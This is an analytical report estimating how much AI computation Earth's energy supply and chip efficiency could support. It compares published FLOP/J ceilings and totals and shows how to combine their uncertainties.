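China can expand AI with less conflict because its grid is larger and growing faster. It connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of this was wind and solar, so the average output is far lower than 429 GW. In 2025, several Chinese provinces offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Halving the bill would save Epoch AI's model data centre less than 4% of its costs. The discount matters more for data centres with Chinese chips because these chips use more electricity for the same work.

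Some Gulf states want to develop data centres as a new industry. The campus that the United Arab Emirates and American partners announced in May 2025 would eventually draw 5 GW, about a quarter of the country's average electricity generation and close to the share that data centres use in Ireland. War could interrupt such plans. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but would probably not derail the overall expansion of computing.

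The same amount of AI would use very different shares of different countries' electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at 2.5% of China's power generation, 5% of America's, 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Objections in smaller countries have little effect on the world total because developers can build elsewhere. If the United States and China each gave AI 15% of their electricity and every other country gave it none, AI would still have 260 GW, or 7% of world generation.

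Local opposition to data centres and national rivalry over AI can both succeed, because opposition usually concerns one site or one region's bills, while rivalry concerns a country's total. The likely result is fewer data centres near cities and more in remote places with their own power plants. Opposition would hold down AI's share of the world's energy only if it became national policy in both the United States and China.

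### Choosing a figure

A reasonable range for AI's share of world electricity is 2–5% around 2030, and a good central figure for the middle of the century is 10%. Kim and colleagues reach 10% for the United States, and it is close to the shares that air conditioning and lighting have held without political conflict. A range of 3–30% around it allows for AI workers that stay expensive to run and for several large countries following Ireland's path. At today's world electricity consumption of 3.3e12 watts, 10% is 3.3e11 watts.

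Assuming a 50% share requires a specific reason, such as enough valuable work for billions of AI workers that each need only about a kilowatt, or a mobilisation like the wartime one of 1943.

AI's share would be different for much larger power budgets. Solar farms on a tenth of all land would supply nearly 70 times the electricity the world now uses, and existing uses could absorb only a small part of that. If somebody built the farms mainly to run AI, AI's share could be well above 50% without taking power from existing users. For satellites that carry their own chips, the share is close to 100%.

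## Choosing an efficiency ceiling and applying it to whole systems

Published values for the formula's efficiency term, measured in FLOP/J, range from 1e12 to 3e19, more than seven orders of magnitude. The table lists four choices from lowest to highest.

| Choice | FLOP/J | What it assumes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained in 2026 | 3e11 to 1e12 | Existing chips doing real work, after all the site's losses | How much AI could run in the next few years? |
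| CMOS ceiling | 4.7e15 at 4 bits, 2.9e14 at 16 bits | Today's kind of transistor, improved as far as it will go | How much could a mature version of today's technology do? |
| Near the Landauer limit | 3e19 at 8 bits | Unknown hardware that erases about 10 bits per operation | Does physics rule out a given amount of computation? |
| Reversible computing | No fixed value | Computers that erase almost nothing | Does a claimed physical limit depend on erasing bits? |

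Only the first row includes losses outside the arithmetic circuits, so the other rows need further corrections before they describe a whole data centre.

### What systems sustain in 2026

The best public evidence comes from large training runs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports running a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 NVIDIA GB300 chips at a combined 1.3e19 FLOP/s, or 1.06e15 FLOP/s per chip. Each chip draws up to 1,400 W. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 to account for the rest of the site brings that to 3,500 W, so the run achieved about 3e11 FLOP/J.

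Smaller runs can be more efficient. With DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, NVIDIA reached 1.65e15 FLOP/s per GB300, which is 4.7e11 FLOP/J with the same overhead. Some of the progress came from software, since throughput for the same model also rose on the older GB200 chip, from 6.1e14 FLOP/s in NVIDIA's early result to 1.05e15 in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

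The company that makes the chips carried out these runs, and most users get less out of the chips. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reviewed NVIDIA's own large clusters and found that training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% that engineers consider healthy. The average covers only the fifth of the work for which utilisation was reported, and some of the reported figures were wrong. One job's reported utilisation was 54%, but counters built into the chips measured 26%, because the software had counted operations the model never performed.

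A utilisation percentage means little without the peak it refers to. Fan and colleagues' 1.06e15 FLOP/s is 42% of the GB300's 16-bit peak but only 7% of its 4-bit peak. Many engineers quote utilisation against the 16-bit peak even for low-precision work. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which trains models mostly with 4-bit numbers, does this and explains that the result measures effective throughput, not how fully the 4-bit circuits are used. Multiplying a 4-bit peak by such a percentage gives a throughput several times too high.

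The estimate of 4e11 FLOP/J for the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 has a milder form of this problem, because it is based on chips sustaining 40% of their 8-bit peak. In the Megatron Core tests, an H100 training with 8-bit numbers sustained 3.7e14 FLOP/s, less than a fifth of its 8-bit peak. That suggests about 2e11 FLOP/J for older chips doing training.

### From a data sheet to the electricity meter

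NVIDIA's Rubin chip (the R200 in Sharma's table) went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA's data sheet gives its 4-bit performance as 5.0e16 FLOP/s for inference, meaning running a finished model, and 3.5e16 for training. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that the chip skips zeros as it encounters them, so it approaches 5.0e16 only when the data contain many zeros, and that many engineers doubt this method will work well. The lower figure is for dense arithmetic, which counts only operations the chip performs, so it is the right starting point.

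| Step | Calculation | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised inference peak, chip alone | 5.0e16 ÷ 2,300 W | 2.2e13 |
| Dense peak, chip alone | 3.5e16 ÷ 2,300 W | 1.5e13 |
| Dense peak, whole rack of 72 chips | 2.52e18 ÷ 227,000 W | 1.1e13 |
| Dense peak, whole site | 1,152 chips × 3.5e16 ÷ 5,000,000 W | 8.1e12 |
| Sustained training | 12% of the dense peak | 9.7e11 |
| After failures and restarts | six-sevenths of the line above | 8e11 |

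The rack figure comes from NVIDIA's planning documents, which give a rating of 227 kW at the highest power setting. It includes the other processors, switches and power supplies that the chips need. The site figure comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a building plan that fits 1,152 chips into 5 MW. The racks account for 3.6 MW of that. The 5 MW already includes cooling, so dividing by a PUE as well would count the cooling twice.

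The 12% is a projection based on NVIDIA's expectation that Rubin will train large models with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 needs. Four times the GB200's 1.05e15 FLOP/s is 4.2e15 FLOP/s, or 12% of Rubin's dense peak. If Rubin reached only the 7% that Fan and colleagues achieved on the GB300, the site would sustain about 6e11 FLOP/J before accounting for failures.

The last step uses NVIDIA's example of a 100 MW site. Facility overhead takes 20 MW, losses in the racks take 10 MW, and failures, restarts and saving the state of the work waste another 10 MW, which leaves 60 MW for useful work. The site's PUE of 1.25 includes only the facility overhead.

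The table also shows why Forethought puts today's efficiency at 1e13 FLOP/J and Sharma puts it at 1e12. Forethought's figure matches the peak of a recent chip at low precision, while Sharma's is a sustained value after losses. Using Forethought's figure without subtracting those losses would overstate a real data centre's computation about tenfold.

Using rated power, by contrast, may make the last two rows of the table somewhat too low. NVIDIA's documents describe rated power as a planning figure, not a prediction of actual draw, and chips waiting for data usually draw less. NVIDIA relies on this gap between rated and actual power when it advertises 40,000 Rubin chips and 1.4e21 FLOP/s for a 100 MW site, or 1.4e13 FLOP/J. At their highest setting, the racks for that many chips would need 126 MW before any cooling, so the site could not run them all at that setting at once.

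Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, because memory often can't supply numbers fast enough. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 terabytes a second, or 3.8e13 four-bit numbers. To sustain 3.5e16 FLOP/s, the chip must use each number in about 900 operations. A model generating text uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition per conversation at each step, so the chip has to process around 450 conversations together to keep its arithmetic circuits fully occupied. A service that needs quick answers may have far fewer conversations to process at once.

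For questions about existing sites or what AI could do by 2030, 1e12 FLOP/J is a convenient value for new hardware, and 3e11 FLOP/J is safer for the average chip in use.

### How far CMOS could go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the best efficiency that chips could reach without abandoning the present technology. They assume 4-bit numbers and add the energy that transistors lose to the energy that wires lose:

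> energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

To hold a bit, a transistor needs an energy barrier high enough to stop heat from pushing electrons across it. Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary chip loses that energy as heat at each switch. Ho and colleagues therefore allow between 3e-20 and 1e-18 joules per switch. They base the number of switches on a known circuit that multiplies 4-bit integers with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of these switch in each operation, the minimum is 30 switches. Their upper estimate is 3,000, which allows for control circuits and other overheads.

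Wires lose energy because the chip supplies them with charge and then discards it. Their capacitance, the charge a wire holds per volt, has stayed at about 2e-10 farads per metre since at least 2007, and the model allows at most a tenfold reduction. The average wire could be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, depending on how far transistors shrink, and each switch charges at least one wire. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

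Transistors also leak current when they are off. Leakage of the kind common in older designs would waste 520 W in a chip the size of an H100, but modern fin-shaped transistors cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave it out of the sum. Leakage still matters at very low voltage, where transistors can't switch off properly and work slowly, so they leak more for each operation. In studies of real circuits, energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts.

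With every input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each cost about 5e-17 joules per operation, which gives 9e15 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and found a geometric mean of 4.7e15. The mean is lower because the larger of the two losses dominates each combination. (Their table puts the most optimistic result for wires alone at 1.3e18 FLOP/J, but their inputs give 1.3e19.)

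The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 9e14 to 2.4e16. Ho and colleagues describe their result as a 50% chance that progress stops by about 4.7e15, which makes that figure a central estimate of the ceiling, not an upper bound. For a true upper bound on CMOS, a better figure is about 1e17, two standard deviations above the mean.

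Voltage and wire length are the inputs that most deserve scrutiny. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.1 to 0.6 volts increases the energy used by wires 36-fold. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues consult projects 0.6 volts, little shrinkage and no fall in capacitance by 2037. With those values and 300 wires per operation, wires alone would limit chips to 2.4e14 FLOP/J, a twentieth of the central estimate. Reaching the central estimate requires more progress than the roadmap projects, though no known physical law prevents it.

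#### Precision and the room that remains

Multiplying two numbers digit by digit takes work that grows with the square of their length. Ho and colleagues therefore divide the 4-bit ceiling by 16 to get a 16-bit ceiling of 2.9e14 FLOP/J. The H100, the leading chip when they wrote, performs 1.4e12 dense 16-bit operations per joule. The ceiling is 207 times higher, which is the source of the common claim that CMOS efficiency can still improve about 200-fold.

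| Precision | CMOS ceiling | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 1.4e12 | 1.7e12 | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2e15 | 2.9e12 | 7.6e12 | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7e15 | No 4-bit mode | 1.5e13 | 310-fold |

Chip makers have used little of that room. From the H100 to Rubin, peak efficiency rose only 1.2-fold at 16 bits and 2.7-fold at 8 bits, or at most 1.6-fold and 3.4-fold if Rubin could keep its full speed at its lower power setting of 1,800 W. According to Chu and colleagues, the gain was smaller at 16 bits because NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, expecting most AI work to move to these shorter formats. At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, a further 150-fold gain would take about 15 years, so the CMOS ceiling is a poor guide to efficiency before about 2040.

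Real chips don't follow the square rule exactly. Rubin is about nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, not the 16 times the rule predicts, because much of a chip does things other than multiply. The ceiling also needs to match the precision of whatever the result will be compared with. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the H100's 16-bit speed, 1e15 FLOP/s, but sets the heat cap using a 4-bit ceiling, 4e15 FLOP/J. Unless a 4-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, the model overstates the room for growth by a factor of up to 16.

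Some recent papers put the efficiency limit of CMOS much lower than Ho and colleagues do. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules), or 1e13 FLOP/J, and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. But Ho and colleagues' ceiling corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16, and Rubin's 4-bit peak is already at 66, so a floor of 100 could hold only for numbers longer than 4 bits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) assigns roughly 1 to 100 femtojoules to devices that would replace digital CMOS, a range that Ho and colleagues think CMOS itself could largely cover.

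#### Memory traffic

The most important omission from the 4.7e15 figure is the energy used to read memory. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and treat them as representative, although they also report that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5e-12 joules. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number uses as much energy as 94,000 operations at the CMOS ceiling.

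Suppose a chip had perfect arithmetic circuits but used each number from memory in only 900 operations, the minimum needed to keep Rubin busy. Memory would then use 22 femtojoules per operation, which would limit the chip to 4.5e13 FLOP/J, only three times Rubin's present peak. Approaching the ceiling would require memory that uses perhaps a hundredth of the energy, or programs that reuse each number far more often. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of training, allow much more reuse. Placing memory on top of the processor would also help by shortening the wires.

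Losses outside the chip also remain. If future sites lost the same proportion as the Rubin site in the worked example, a 4-bit ceiling of 4.7e15 would fall to about 3e14 at the meter. With 50% utilisation and only a fifth of the power lost on the way to the chips, the figure would be 2e15. A long-run estimate for working CMOS systems should fall between those two values. A bound should leave the losses out, because engineers might eliminate most of them.

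### Near the Landauer limit

An estimate can allow for unknown hardware by starting from physical limits instead of transistors. Forethought starts with the Landauer limit, rounded to 3e20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures per operation, which gives 3e19 FLOP/J, 6.5 orders of magnitude above its figure of 1e13 FLOP/J for today's chips.

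Forethought calls this a rough limit for irreversible computing, but the estimate assumes that most of the work inside each operation is reversible. A multiplier produces many intermediate bits, and an ordinary circuit erases them all. Keeping the total near 10 erased bits per operation would require a circuit that undoes its intermediate steps without erasing them. The estimate also assumes that each erasure uses only the Landauer minimum, with no extra energy for reliability. Ho and colleagues' most optimistic figure for transistors without wires is 1.1e18 FLOP/J at 4 bits, or about 3e17 at 8 bits. For ordinary irreversible hardware, 3e17 FLOP/J is the better ceiling, a hundredth of Forethought's.

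On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. The energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to absolute temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to the warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

Comparisons with the Landauer limit can also measure different gaps. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that today's logic gates use a thousand to a million times the limit each time they switch, but that AI hardware as a whole is 1e19 to 1e20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The second gap is measured per token, which is the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. A token contains only a few bits, but producing it takes about a trillion operations. Closing that gap would require doing those operations with almost no energy, so multiplying today's FLOP/J by 1e19 would not give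 a valid ceiling.

A ceiling of 3e19 is appropriate for testing a claim that physics forbids some amount of computation, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because nobody has a design for a machine that would approach it.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run backwards. It can work out an answer, copy it, and then run in reverse to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and information has to be erased only when someone later discards the answer.

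The circuits must also avoid wasting energy as they switch. In an ordinary chip, charge rushes into a wire and loses energy to resistance. Adiabatic circuits reduce this loss by raising the voltage gradually, and taking ten times as long cuts it about tenfold. Ho and colleagues exclude these circuits from their estimate because chips would have to be substantially redesigned, with signals timed to arrive together.

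Reversible computing has no fixed FLOP/J, because running more slowly keeps improving efficiency until leakage dominates energy use. Figures from Litowitz and colleagues give a rough idea of how far present practice is from the thermodynamic minimum. If producing a token required only the energy to erase the token itself, a trillion operations would use about 5e-20 joules, which is 2e31 FLOP/J. At that extreme, according to *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), only better algorithms, not better hardware, could further reduce the energy that intelligence requires.

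A reversible chip that runs at a tenth of its speed uses about a hundredth of the power, but the same work then takes ten times as many chips. Electricity makes up only about 7% of an AI data centre's costs, so today the extra chips would cost far more than the energy they saved. Running slowly would become attractive if chips were very cheap and energy or heat were the binding limit, which is the situation in the largest power budgets. Anyone who argues that energy will cap computation at some enormous total therefore also needs to explain why nobody would build slower, reversible machines.

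## Multiplying the terms and comparing published totals

Published totals for AI computation on Earth range from 2e25 to 7e34 FLOP/s, a gap of nine and a half orders of magnitude. Some are rates per second, some are totals per year, and some are only multiples of today's computation. The table converts them all to FLOP/s and average watts. Multiplying the last two columns gives the total.

| Published total | FLOP/s | Power for AI (W) | FLOP/J |
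|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, all present energy use | 2e25 | 2.0e13 | 1e12 |
| Epoch AI, low end of GATE's range | 2.7e27 | 1.6e13 | 1.6e14 |
| Sharma, planetary budget | 1e28 | 1e16 | 1e12 |
| Forethought, Earth, CMOS chips | 4e30 | 2.2e15 | 2e15 |
| Epoch AI, GATE's default | 6e30 | 1.6e15 | 4e15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, Earth | 3e32 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, high end of GATE's range | 1.6e34 | 1.6e17 | 1e17 |
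| Forethought, Earth, near the Landauer limit | 7e34 | 2.2e15 | 3e19 |
| Sharma, the Sun's full output | 4e38 | 3.8e26 | 1e12 |
| Forethought, the Sun, near the Landauer limit | 7e43 | 2.2e24 | 3e19 |

Two of the sources give yearly totals, which have to be divided by 3.15e7, the number of seconds in a year, to get FLOP/s. Epoch AI sets GATE's limit at 2e38 FLOP/year and lets users vary it from 8.6e34 to 5e41. Erdil and Besiroglu write that 1e40 FLOP/year seems feasible on Earth.

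Forethought estimates only how much AI computation could grow: about 5 orders of magnitude from energy on Earth, 9 more from space, and 2 to 6 from better chips. To convert these into FLOP/s, the table takes AI's share as 20%, the middle of Forethought's 10–30% range, and applies it to 3,000 times today's 3.7e12 watts of electricity. For chip efficiency, it starts from Forethought's 1e13 FLOP/J.

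The table's figures are about nine times higher than Forethought's rounded numbers would give. A 300,000-fold increase in power is 5.5 orders of magnitude, and an increase in efficiency from 1e13 to 3e19 FLOP/J is another 6.5, but Forethought rounds both down before adding them.

### Efficiency explains most of the gap

The highest total for Earth, from Forethought, is 9.5 orders of magnitude above the lowest, from Sharma. Forethought assumes 110 times as much power for AI and hardware that is 30 million times as efficient, so efficiency accounts for 7.5 of the 9.5 orders of magnitude.

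Sharma uses 2026 efficiency for every budget, even the Sun's full output, which nobody could collect with 2026 technology. He also considers efficiencies of 1e13, 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/J for 2035, which would raise his total for present energy use to between 2e26 and 2e28 FLOP/s. Reaching 1e15 FLOP/J would require efficiency to more than double every year. At the recent growth rate of 40% a year, chips would reach about 2e13 FLOP/J by 2035.

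GATE's default and Forethought's total for CMOS chips differ by less than a factor of two. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on the CMOS study by Ho and colleagues. GATE bases its power figure on a cap on waste heat, while Forethought separately bases its figure on a share of solar electricity, but neither method gives a reason to expect the two figures to agree.

The total of 1e40 FLOP/year is harder to reproduce, because Erdil and Besiroglu don't show how they reached it. At the central CMOS ceiling of 4.7e15 FLOP/J, that much computation would take 6.7e16 watts of electricity. This is 79% of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface, but the best solar cells convert only 39% of ordinary sunlight. It is also more than the 4.4e16 watts their paper gives for all the sunlight hitting Earth. With 16-bit numbers, the computation would take 1.1e18 watts, over six times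 the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere.

Better hardware would remove the problem. Near the Landauer limit, at 3e19 FLOP/J, the same computation would need only 1.1e13 watts, about half of humanity's present energy use. Even CMOS doesn't strictly rule out the computation. If the CMOS efficiency ceiling were 1e17 FLOP/J, two standard deviations above the central estimate, the computers would need 3.2e15 watts, twice GATE's heat cap.

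Erdil and Besiroglu say they considered only fundamental physical limits, and 1e40 is reasonable on that basis, but it is a poor guide to what known kinds of chips could do. GATE's default is 50 times lower because it assumes CMOS chips and a limit on heat, not because of new evidence about physics.

### Power budgets and shares

Power accounts for more of the width of GATE's range than efficiency does. The low end uses humanity's present energy consumption, 5e20 joules a year, and the high end uses all the heat Earth radiates, 5e24 joules a year. These differ by four orders of magnitude. The efficiency term, taken at two standard deviations either side of the CMOS estimate, adds another 2.8 orders of magnitude.

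GATE has no term for AI's share, so computing can use the entire heat allowance. That much energy would cost about $140 trillion a year at 1 cent per kWh, the long-run price Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in the model. This is more than the world economy now produces, so the limit could matter only in a far larger economy.

Sharma also leaves AI's share out of his headline totals but gives separate results for smaller shares. With 1% of a planetary budget, AI would have 1e26 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the figure in the table.

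Forethought does include AI's share of electricity, but multiplies it by the growth of all energy capture. This is correct only if electricity and total energy grow by the same factor. Electricity now equals less than a fifth of primary energy, but an economy that ran on solar panels would get nearly all its energy as electricity. If total energy capture grew 3,000-fold and all of it were electricity, the electricity supply would grow 16,000-fold. AI's 20% would then be 1.2e16 watts, more than five times the figure in the table. The table uses the lower figure because the higher one would require better solar cells than any yet built.

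Forethought's 300,000-fold increase also applies only to the AI industry of early 2025. Multiplying the 30 GW that AI draws in late 2026 by 300,000 gives 9e15 watts, or 80% of all the electricity in the scenario.

### Precision, overheads and starting points

Numerical precision can change a total by up to a factor of 16. GATE's default counts 4-bit operations and is equivalent to about 4e29 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI converts the CMOS ceiling to 16 bits when estimating how cheap hardware could become, but then uses the 4-bit value in the calculation.

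Forethought also mixes precisions, but this affects its result less. It applies a 200-fold improvement measured at 16 bits to a starting efficiency typical of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The product, 2e15 FLOP/J, is still usable because it lies between the 8-bit and 4-bit ceilings.

Sharma's efficiency figure allows for cooling and other losses, but the totals from GATE and Forethought do not. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in data centres generally and about 75% in large ones built for AI. Leaving out these losses therefore overstates a total by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, which is a small error compared with the others.

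Multiples of today's computation can mislead even when the final totals agree. Epoch AI starts GATE with 1e28 FLOP/year for running AI systems in 2025, after reducing estimates of the world's computing stock tenfold because not all of it would be available for AI. The default limit is 10.3 orders of magnitude above that. Forethought's assumptions imply a starting point 200 times higher than GATE's, so the CMOS total for Earth is only 7.8 orders of magnitude above it. A reader who compared only the multiples would conclude that GATE allows 300 times as much computation, although the totals are nearly the same.

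The largest multiples include gains from software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds up 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy, but 12 in each total come from better software. The remaining 11 and 20 are the figures to compare with totals in FLOP/s.

### Combining uncertain factors

GATE multiplies the lowest energy by the lowest efficiency to get the bottom of its range, and the highest energy by the highest efficiency to get the top. This is a sensible way to set the limits of a slider in a model, but it exaggerates the likely range, because two independent quantities will rarely both be at their extremes.

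Logarithms give a better method. They turn the product into a sum, and when independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add too:

> log(total) = log(power budget) + log(energy share) + log(FLOP/J) − log(PUE)
>
> spread of the total = √(spread of power² + spread of share² + spread of FLOP/J² + spread of PUE²)

The spread can be a standard deviation or half the width of a 90% range, as long as every input uses the same measure. For example, if an input has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of its middle value, its spread is the base-10 logarithm of 3, or about 0.48 orders of magnitude. The total's middle value is the product of the inputs' middle values.

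GATE's energy range extends a factor of 100 either side of the default, and its efficiency range extends a factor of 25. These are spreads of 2 and 1.4 orders of magnitude, which combine to √(2² + 1.4²) = 2.44, or a factor of 275. If each input range covers two standard deviations either way, the equivalent range for the total is 7e35 to 6e40 FLOP/year. The published range is nearly 80 times wider.

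The rule works only for inputs that are independent of each other. If two inputs tend to be high together, the sum under the square root gains an extra term:

> extra term = 2 × correlation × spread of one input × spread of the other

A correlation of 1 means that the inputs always move together, so multiplying the extremes is correct. Some correlation is likely. A society that built enormous power plants would probably do so largely to run AI, so a high power budget would come with a high share. More efficient chips would make more AI work worth paying for, which could also raise the share.

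Ho and colleagues faced the same problem with wire length, capacitance and voltage, whose correlations they did not know. Their simulation drew the strength of the correlation at random and reversed its direction half the time, which widened the range of results for wires. They argue that even this crude correction is better than assuming independence, which would make the estimate overconfident.

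Counting the same uncertainty twice causes the opposite error, making the range too wide. Sharma puts the joint uncertainty of his brain-equivalent counts at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. His formula for this uncertainty includes both the share of energy that goes to cognition and the share of computing that is AI. His tables use only the energy share, which already accounts for AI's part, so the formula counts that part twice.

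### Three worked totals

The examples below apply the method to the American grid in about 2030, to the energy the world uses now, and to an Earth where waste heat sets the limit. Each cell gives a middle value and an uncertainty factor. The true value should lie within that factor of the middle value, in either direction, with 90% probability. These factors are judgements, except the one for the CMOS ceiling, which follows from the standard deviation that Ho and colleagues report.

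| Input | US grid, about 2030 | Present world energy | Heat-limited Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity available (W) | 6e11, factor 1.1 | 5e12, factor 1.6 | 1.4e15, factor 7 |
| AI's share | 8%, factor 2 | 10%, factor 3 | 30%, factor 3 |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit (FLOP/J) | Not used | 4.7e15, factor 14 | 4.7e15, factor 14 |
| Part of the ceiling left after losses | Not used | 17%, factor 2.6 | 17%, factor 2.6 |
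| Sustained FLOP/J | 1e12, factor 3 | 8e14, factor 17 | 8e14, factor 17 |
| Middle total (FLOP/s) | 5e22 | 4e26 | 3e29 |
| 90% range (FLOP/s) | 1.3e22 to 1.8e23 | 2e25 to 9e27 | 9e27 to 1e31 |

#### The American grid

American electricity demand averaged 5.2e11 watts in 2025. Data centres are pushing it up, and the example assumes 15% growth by 2030, to 6e11 watts. A share of 8% is close to the 7.2% that Litowitz and colleagues expect for 2028. The average AI chip now in use sustains about 3e11 FLOP/J, and four years of 40% annual improvement would bring that to roughly 1e12. This value already includes cooling, so it doesn't need to be divided by PUE.

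The middle total is 6e11 × 0.08 × 1e12, or about 5e22 FLOP/s. The spreads of the three terms, in log10 units, are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.48, which add in quadrature to 0.57, or a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the extremes would give a factor of 6.6.

A check against language-model output suggests the range may be too optimistic for chatbots. AI World reports an estimate by Litowitz and colleagues that 326 TWh a year could supply about 225,000 tokens a day for every American. For 340 million people, that is 42 joules per token. At roughly a trillion operations per token, the hardware would sustain only 2.4e10 FLOP/J, less than a tenth of what large training runs achieve. Some difference is expected, because chips generating text often wait for memory. If text generation dominated and stayed this inefficient, the grid would support about 1e21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the low end of the range.

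Something other than electricity may also be limiting output. According to AI World, American AI systems generate about 125 tokens per person per day, while the energy ceiling at 2024 levels of infrastructure is around 44,500. Litowitz and colleagues conclude that the limit was the number of installed chips.

#### Present world energy

People already use an average of 3.3e12 watts of electricity, and burning all the world's fuel in power plants would raise the supply to about 8e12 watts. The middle value is 5e12 watts. The efficiency figures describe a mature version of today's chips, which might fall 57% to 94% short of the theoretical ceiling because of idle circuits, cooling and other overheads.

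The middle total is 4e26 FLOP/s, 20 times Sharma's estimate for the same world energy supply. Sharma gives AI 40 times as much power but assumes chips that are only 1/800 as efficient. His estimate is for 2026 hardware, while the middle total assumes hardware that may take decades to develop.

#### The heat-limited Earth

The low end of the power range, 2e14 watts, is what nuclear plants could deliver if their heat were allowed to warm the planet by 1 °C. The high end, 1e16 watts, is the lower of Carl Shulman's suggestions for solar power, which adds less heat. The middle estimate for AI's share of the power, 30%, allows for other industries that would grow if energy were this plentiful.

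The middle total of 3e29 FLOP/s is about a twentieth of GATE's default, mainly because GATE allocates the whole energy budget to computing and subtracts no losses. The default is still inside the 90% range. A correlation of 0.5 between power and share would widen the range from a factor of 36 to 48.

With a range this wide, a few very high possibilities pull the average up to about 11 times the median, or nearly 4e30 FLOP/s. A reported average should be labeled as one, because readers will otherwise take it for a typical outcome.

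These ranges are estimates, whereas an upper bound sets every factor to its most favorable value. For CMOS chips on a heat-limited Earth, that means 1e16 watts, a 100% share, 1e17 FLOP/J and no losses, which gives 1e33 FLOP/s. This is 3,000 times the middle estimate, so the middle estimate is far too low to serve as an upper bound.

### Which input to improve first

Since variances add, each input's part of the total variance shows how much a better figure for it would help.

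| Input | US grid, about 2030 | Present world energy | Heat-limited Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity available | 1% | 2% | 29% |
| AI's share | 28% | 13% | 9% |
| Efficiency, including losses | 71% | 85% | 61% |

In every case, the estimate of efficiency most needs improving, though the work required differs. For the American grid, data center operators could measure how much computation their chips perform and how much power whole sites draw, especially when the chips are generating text. A more exact figure for the grid's output would hardly improve the estimate of total computation.

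For the two long-run cases, the CMOS ceiling is the main uncertainty. The input with the widest range is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, which Ho and colleagues put between 30 and 3,000. As evidence from a real chip, they divide the H100's transistors by the operations it performs in each clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation. If a third of those transistors are used for 16-bit operations, the chip uses roughly ten times as many as a bare multiplier would need. Similar counts for chips built only for AI could show how much of this overhead designers can remove.

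If such work narrowed the range from a hundredfold to tenfold, and if the same count determines the energy lost in both transistors and wires, the standard deviation of the ceiling would fall from 0.7 to about 0.5 orders of magnitude. The ceiling's range for present world energy would then shrink from a factor of 21 either way to a factor of 11. Halving the uncertainty in AI's share, measured in orders of magnitude, would instead reduce the factor only from 21 to 18, and knowing the power supply exactly would reduce it only to about 20.

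The estimate of the power budget for a heat-limited Earth is also worth improving. Much of its uncertainty comes from how much warming people would accept and whether they would use reactors or solar panels. Research on chips can't settle either question, so an author should state the chosen temperature limit and power source, and give separate totals for other choices.

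## Converting total compute into brain-equivalents and AI workers

A total in FLOP/s means little to most people, so authors often convert it to a number of minds or workers. Some divide it by an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Others skip the total and divide the power supply by the 20 watts that a brain uses. Still others measure how much computation existing AI systems need to do a day of human work. For the same power supply, these methods can give answers that differ by a factor of several thousand.

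### Dividing by the brain's computation

The usual figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, comes from a 2020 investigation by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do.

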